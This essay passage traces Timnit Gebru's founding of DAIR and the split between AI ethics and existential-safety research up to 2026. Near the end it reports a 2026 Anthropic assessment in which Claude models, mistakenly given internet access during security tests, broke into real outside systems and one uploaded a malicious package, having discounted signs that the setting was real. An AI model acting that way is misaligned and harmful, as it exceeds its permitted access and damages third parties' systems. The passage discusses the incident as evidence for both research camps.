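Gebru had concluded that she could not do the work she wanted inside a company, so she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google removed her. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) presents it as a "community-rooted" counter to the influence of large technology companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru wanted to stop "fighting from the inside" and show that an institution could run on different incentives.

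Gebru thought that elite universities, the obvious alternative to industry, were too closely tied to the same companies, so she raised $3.7 million from foundations. DAIR's announcement names the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders, and press reports that day added the Rockefeller Foundation. The latter's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 for the institute the following March, so Rockefeller may have promised the money before it was ready to say so publicly.

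Gebru didn't fully trust foundations either. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* quotes an article in which she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy". If she offended a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs too. She wanted DAIR to earn a growing share of its income from consulting on AI ethics, and she called for governments to fund independent research. Consulting would spread the risk, though clients can be offended as easily as donors.

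DAIR began as a sponsored project of the nonprofit Code for Science & Society and planned to become a separate nonprofit later. Code for Science & Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* names DAIR's first advisers as Safiya Noble, an American scholar known for her work on bias in search engines, and Ciira wa Maina, a Kenyan data scientist. The institute intended to develop AI systems "created by and for Black people in the US and Africa" and to put members of those communities in charge.

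DAIR is called "distributed" because its staff can live anywhere. In TNW's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021), Gebru objected to research that claims to be rooted in a community but requires its members to move to Silicon Valley. People who stay in their community are more likely to know which questions matter there, and the answers will affect them. She also wanted DAIR to acknowledge or pay the people it studied, and to let its researchers publish what they found about AI's harms without asking a company first.

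### Mapping the legacy of apartheid

DAIR's first project was about South Africa's townships, where apartheid governments had forced Black people to live apart from the white population. Many townships are still poor and crowded, and some lie beside wealthy suburbs. Official land-use data put townships and suburbs in the same residential category, which makes it hard to tell whether the division is shrinking.

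Raesetje Sefala, a DAIR fellow, worked with Gebru and others to show the difference using satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017. They used existing land-use maps and building coordinates to label each part of an image as a wealthy area, a non-wealthy area, non-residential land or vacant land. The dataset covers 6,768 images from all nine provinces. A computer-vision model can learn from the labelled images to classify others, and comparing images of the same place from different years shows how its neighbourhoods have changed.

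The analysis suggested that in one poor, densely populated region, most of the vacant land had become housing for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017. The result is striking because that land could have relieved crowding in the townships. But it covers only one region and six years, and satellite images can't show who decided to build there or why. The dataset is probably more important than the finding, because researchers and housing campaigners can use it to check other places. Sefala's paper was already finished when DAIR opened, so much of the work must have begun earlier.

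### Data workers and an award

Later projects moved closer to the AI industry. In 2024 DAIR published research with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin on data workers, the people who label training examples and moderate content for technology companies, often through contractors. The workers acted as researchers and described conditions in their own workplaces, which the project presented as exploitation. Such accounts are strong evidence that particular abuses happen, but weaker evidence of how common they are. The method fits Gebru's original plan well, since the people who knew the problem best chose what to report.

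Dylan Baker of DAIR describes other work there, including collecting and analyzing social media data on a large scale, running workshops called Possible Futures, and maintaining a library of zines (small, informally published booklets) that present research to people who don't read academic papers. DAIR has also joined public arguments about AI policy, such as the one over the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

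On 30 September 2026 Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the alternative Nobel. Jakob von Uexkull founded it in 1980 by selling part of his stamp collection, after the Nobel Foundation rejected his proposals for new prizes. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honoured Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and lived experience. The other recipients, chosen from 200 nominations, were a Pakistani lawyer, a Georgian legal rights group and a network of women farmers in southern Africa, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Demokraatti's *Postimerkkikeräilijän säätiö palkitsi tekoälytutkijan* (2026) reported that the prize was worth one million kronor, about €88,000. The award is good evidence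 of Gebru's standing among human rights organisations, but it is less useful for judging DAIR because it recognised her whole career.

### What independence has cost

DAIR has done best at what Gebru could control directly. None of the funders it named at its launch is a technology company, and no product team reviews its papers. The township and data-worker projects also gave people affected by a problem a real part in studying it.

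DAIR has made less progress in showing another way to build AI. At the launch, Gebru talked about using AI to address food shortages and climate change, but DAIR's main projects have mostly documented harms. The township dataset comes closest to the constructive work she had in mind, and even that is a resource for researchers. There is also little sign that DAIR has loosened the large companies' hold on AI development, although it would be unfair to expect that of an institute its size. It launched with $3.7 million, less than the FAccT conference would have cost over five years at 2022 prices.

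Leaving Google also meant losing influence over its products. The Ethical AI team had helped shape Google's cloud and face-recognition services. DAIR can criticise a product freely, but usually only after its release, and it has to persuade the company from outside. It has sensibly chosen subjects it can study without anyone's permission, such as satellite images and workers' own accounts. That leaves out how a company's unreleased models behave and how much energy they use.

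More public money would help with part of this. In August 2026 NSF, a US government agency that funds science, announced regional hubs to give researchers more computing power. Researchers could use it to train and test their own models, but they would still need a company's consent to look inside one of its models.

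## Did these events split AI ethics from existential safety?

The division between AI ethics and existential safety is older than the dispute at Google. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the camps "presentist" and "futurist" and tried to reconcile them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, thought the divide was a mistake because current policies and research directions could shape what much more advanced systems do later.

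Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, described open hostility between the two camps ten months before Google removed Gebru. They argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate how advanced the AI is with how distant, how certain, and how extreme its effects are. Research on how today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations, for example, concerns near-term AI but long-term effects. The labels also led people to misread each other's arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the danger of superintelligence famous. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, though Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon.

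So Google cannot have caused the split, though it could have widened it. The Stochastic Parrots paper is also an unlikely cause, since it does not discuss extinction and its authors were in contact with the other camp. Bender traces the phrase "stochastic parrot" partly to an email from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist prominent in the debate about existential risk. Jack Clark of OpenAI gave feedback on the draft, according to Dynamically Typed's *Google AI's ethics crisis, an adversarial attack on deepfake detectors*. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, a sign that existential-safety work was moving into companies.

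Later readers still brought the Stochastic Parrots paper into the dispute between AI ethics and existential safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites it for a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, although the Stochastic Parrots paper never mentions longtermism.

### Reactions and new critics in 2021

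On the day Google fired Mitchell, a Google employee who worried about existential risk argued online that the two dismissals were also bad for that cause. The employee expected that making an advanced system safe would probably make it somewhat worse at its job, and that a manager would object. The employee had hoped that teams like Ethical AI would be established enough to win the argument by the time such a dispute arose, but Google had just shown how it treated such a team when it got in the way.

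Few of the replies took this up. One reader said that the events had nothing to do with AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and were part of the culture war. Another found them too messy to be worth attention. One discussion can't represent a community, but the attitude in this one was closer to avoidance than hostility. That was a pity, because the employee's argument was good and didn't require taking a view on Gebru.

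The sharper attacks that year went in the other direction. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, wrote two essays against longtermism. The first, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), mainly attacked calculations like one by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They had reasoned that if 10^14 people are still to be born, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres objected that such sums can make almost any present suffering look negligible, including most of the damage from climate change, and that billionaires find the conclusion convenient. By October, in the second essay, *Against longtermism*, Torres was calling longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

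Torres did not always quote fairly. The Current Affairs essay presents Bostrom as declaring that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and he was working out what their theory implies. This does not refute the objection to the arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill did write that one can often ignore, at least to begin with, all of an action's effects in the first hundred years.

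A more careful critique came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Luke Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of extinction had become tied to a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, so it would apply even if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction risks separately from the question of what an ideal future contains, and to give the public more say over both.

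In a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available, and a main source of support for existential-safety work.) MacAskill replied that he would like to fund such criticism, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy, the largest of those funders, said that anyone who predicted it would be angry had not spoken for it. The case uncomfortably resembles Google's, but Google gave an order, whereas these researchers anticipated one that the funders say they would never have given. Anticipating an order can suppress work as effectively as receiving one, and it leaves researchers with nobody to complain to.

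Torres's critique started from climate change, and Cremer and Kemp's from moral philosophy and the methods of risk assessment. None of these critiques started from Google, and all of them would probably have appeared even if Gebru had kept her job.

Others looked for common ground. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked this way. As a warning, Stix and Maas pointed to nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 entrenched a caricature of the field and may have reduced its researchers' influence over policy.

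*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a DeepMind survey published that December by Laura Weidinger, John Mellor and colleagues, came close to this in practice. It drew on the parrots paper and listed 21 risks in six groups, including discrimination and malicious use. Its authors included Abeba Birhane, known for finding racist and misogynistic material in training datasets, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on aligning advanced AI.

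### The case for each side

AI ethics researchers start from harms that have already happened. When face-recognition software leads police to arrest the wrong man, there is a victim, a company that sold the software and a police force that trusted it, so a court or regulator can investigate who was responsible. Talk of machines escaping human control shifts the blame to the machine and leaves these people out. It can also flatter the companies, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. A government that can't hold a company accountable for a wrongful arrest is unlikely to control that company when the stakes are higher.

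Existential-safety researchers reply that documented evidence of extinction would come too late. If controlling a very capable system is hard, people need to start on the problem before such a system exists, and AI's progress since 2021 has made the claim that the problem is remote much less convincing. This argument doesn't depend on longtermism. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If that were right, the expected toll among the eight billion people now alive would be 400 million.

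The 5% figure is the weak point because it is an opinion about an event with no precedent. A critic who thinks the true figure is a thousand times lower would calculate 400,000 expected deaths, which would make the danger one of many serious problems. Much of the disagreement over priorities is about this figure and whether it is responsible to act on such an estimate at all. Differences in moral philosophy seem to matter less than Torres's essays suggest.

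The two cases also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to reduce that damage. Many AI ethics researchers would find that a poor reason, because it treats relieving people's present suffering as a means to something else, but it would support some of the same policies.

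### The quarrel in public

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, a November 2022 essay for Wired, Gebru argued that wealthy believers in effective altruism had put fortunes into companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the name of safety, and that the companies had then built the kind of model she had warned about. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors.

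Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned extinction. DAIR opened that month with $3.7 million. Gebru's criticism is strongest when a donor has also invested in an AI company, because the donor then gains when the company's models sell. Existential-safety researchers could answer that they can't study the most advanced models without access to them, and that AI ethics also depends on rich people's foundations. Both replies are true, but the donor still has a conflict of interest.

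In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter claimed that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to humanity, and cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, although the paper argues nearly the opposite about the models' intelligence.

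Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied on 31 March through DAIR. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for generated media, which their own paper had suggested. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored the harm AI was already doing. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

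Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors had good reason to object to the pause letter's citation of "Stochastic Parrots". Their charge that the letter ignored present harms was weaker, since it also asked for outside audits and for legal liability when AI causes harm. The letter and the reply had much in common on policy. This was a very good opportunity for what Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, but nobody took it. Gebru and her co-authors cared a great deal about the reasons, because they believed that people taught to fear AI would stop scrutinizing the companies building it.

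Gebru and Torres set out the history behind this view in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper traces them to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century and argues that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk magazine, the writer Ozy Brennan replied that the label lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here, including whether AGI should be built as soon as possible or not at all.

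Brennan seems right about that. Tracing an idea's origins also doesn't settle whether it is true. But Gebru and Torres make a second argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. An engineer tests a bridge or a drug against what it is supposed to do. They argue that a system supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can show that it is safe, and that researchers should build tools with defined tasks instead. People in the existential-safety community who want to halt AGI could accept almost all of this. They are closer to Gebru on whether AGI is a sound goal than to colleagues who joined AI companies because they believe someone will build it anyway and had better do so carefully.

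### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 discussion of human extinction from AI reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about it when AI already posed risks. The editors' complaint rests partly on a psychological claim that researchers can test.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in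 the third, they rated all three.

The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale of what AI could cause, but they did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

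This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But critics such as Gebru were mostly worried about where funding, expertise and regulators' attention go, and a study of people reading five headlines in one sitting can't settle that. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while foundations have limited budgets and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, draws this distinction and treats the question of funding, expertise and attention as open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible.

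### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

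The separation is real, but some of the paper's more dramatic findings are weaker than they look. Roytburg and Miller stress that 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, which they take as a sign of fragility. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the effect arises because a few people in any research network write a great many papers. And 51% of the authors with two or more papers had a record that mixed the fields. The study also defines "safety" broadly, including technical work on robustness by people who may never think about extinction.

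The study can't show whether the fields moved apart after Gebru's removal, because its data begin in 2020, the year she was removed, and it includes no year-by-year measure of separation. A test would need the same network for earlier years, perhaps 2015 to 2019. Even then, ChatGPT, the collapse of FTX and the surge of investment in AI could also explain a split.

The most plausible effect of the removal was to turn Gebru from a manager inside Google into the best-known critic outside it, and to give her and her supporters a vivid reason to distrust any safety work that an AI company pays for. This effect would not show up in counts of co-authors. The distrust appears throughout the Wired essay and the reply to the pause letter. The disagreement would have existed without her removal, though perhaps in a milder form.

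### Common ground by 2026

Researchers from the two traditions still work together. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Its authors include Emma Strubell, whose carbon estimates the parrots paper used, and Deborah Raji, who had written papers with Gebru and Mitchell. The report has sections on bias, privacy, the environment and market concentration, so Roytburg and Miller's complaint that it largely neglects bias is too harsh.

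They have also taken the same side. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a leading AI ethics group, and the Future of Life Institute both opposed a plan in the US Congress to block states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan. Stix and Maas thought cooperation would work this way, with neither group having to accept the other's reasons.

Events in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real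 and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Someone worried about losing control of AI can see this as a small version of the failure they fear, in which a capable system pursues its task and disregards evidence that it should stop. Stix and Maas asked in 2021 whether failures in existing systems could serve as such early demonstrations, and these are better candidates than anything available then. An AI ethics researcher can accept the same facts but emphasise that a company built software that could break into computers, connected it to the internet by mistake and then published a report about the software's conduct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may in this way overstate a system's independence and obscure the human decisions around it. The first reading calls for better-aligned models and the second for holding the company liable, but there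 is no reason not to have both.

Distrust of AI companies has spread to the existential-safety side. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk, organised another calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Gebru made much the same complaint in 2022 about companies founded in the name of safety.
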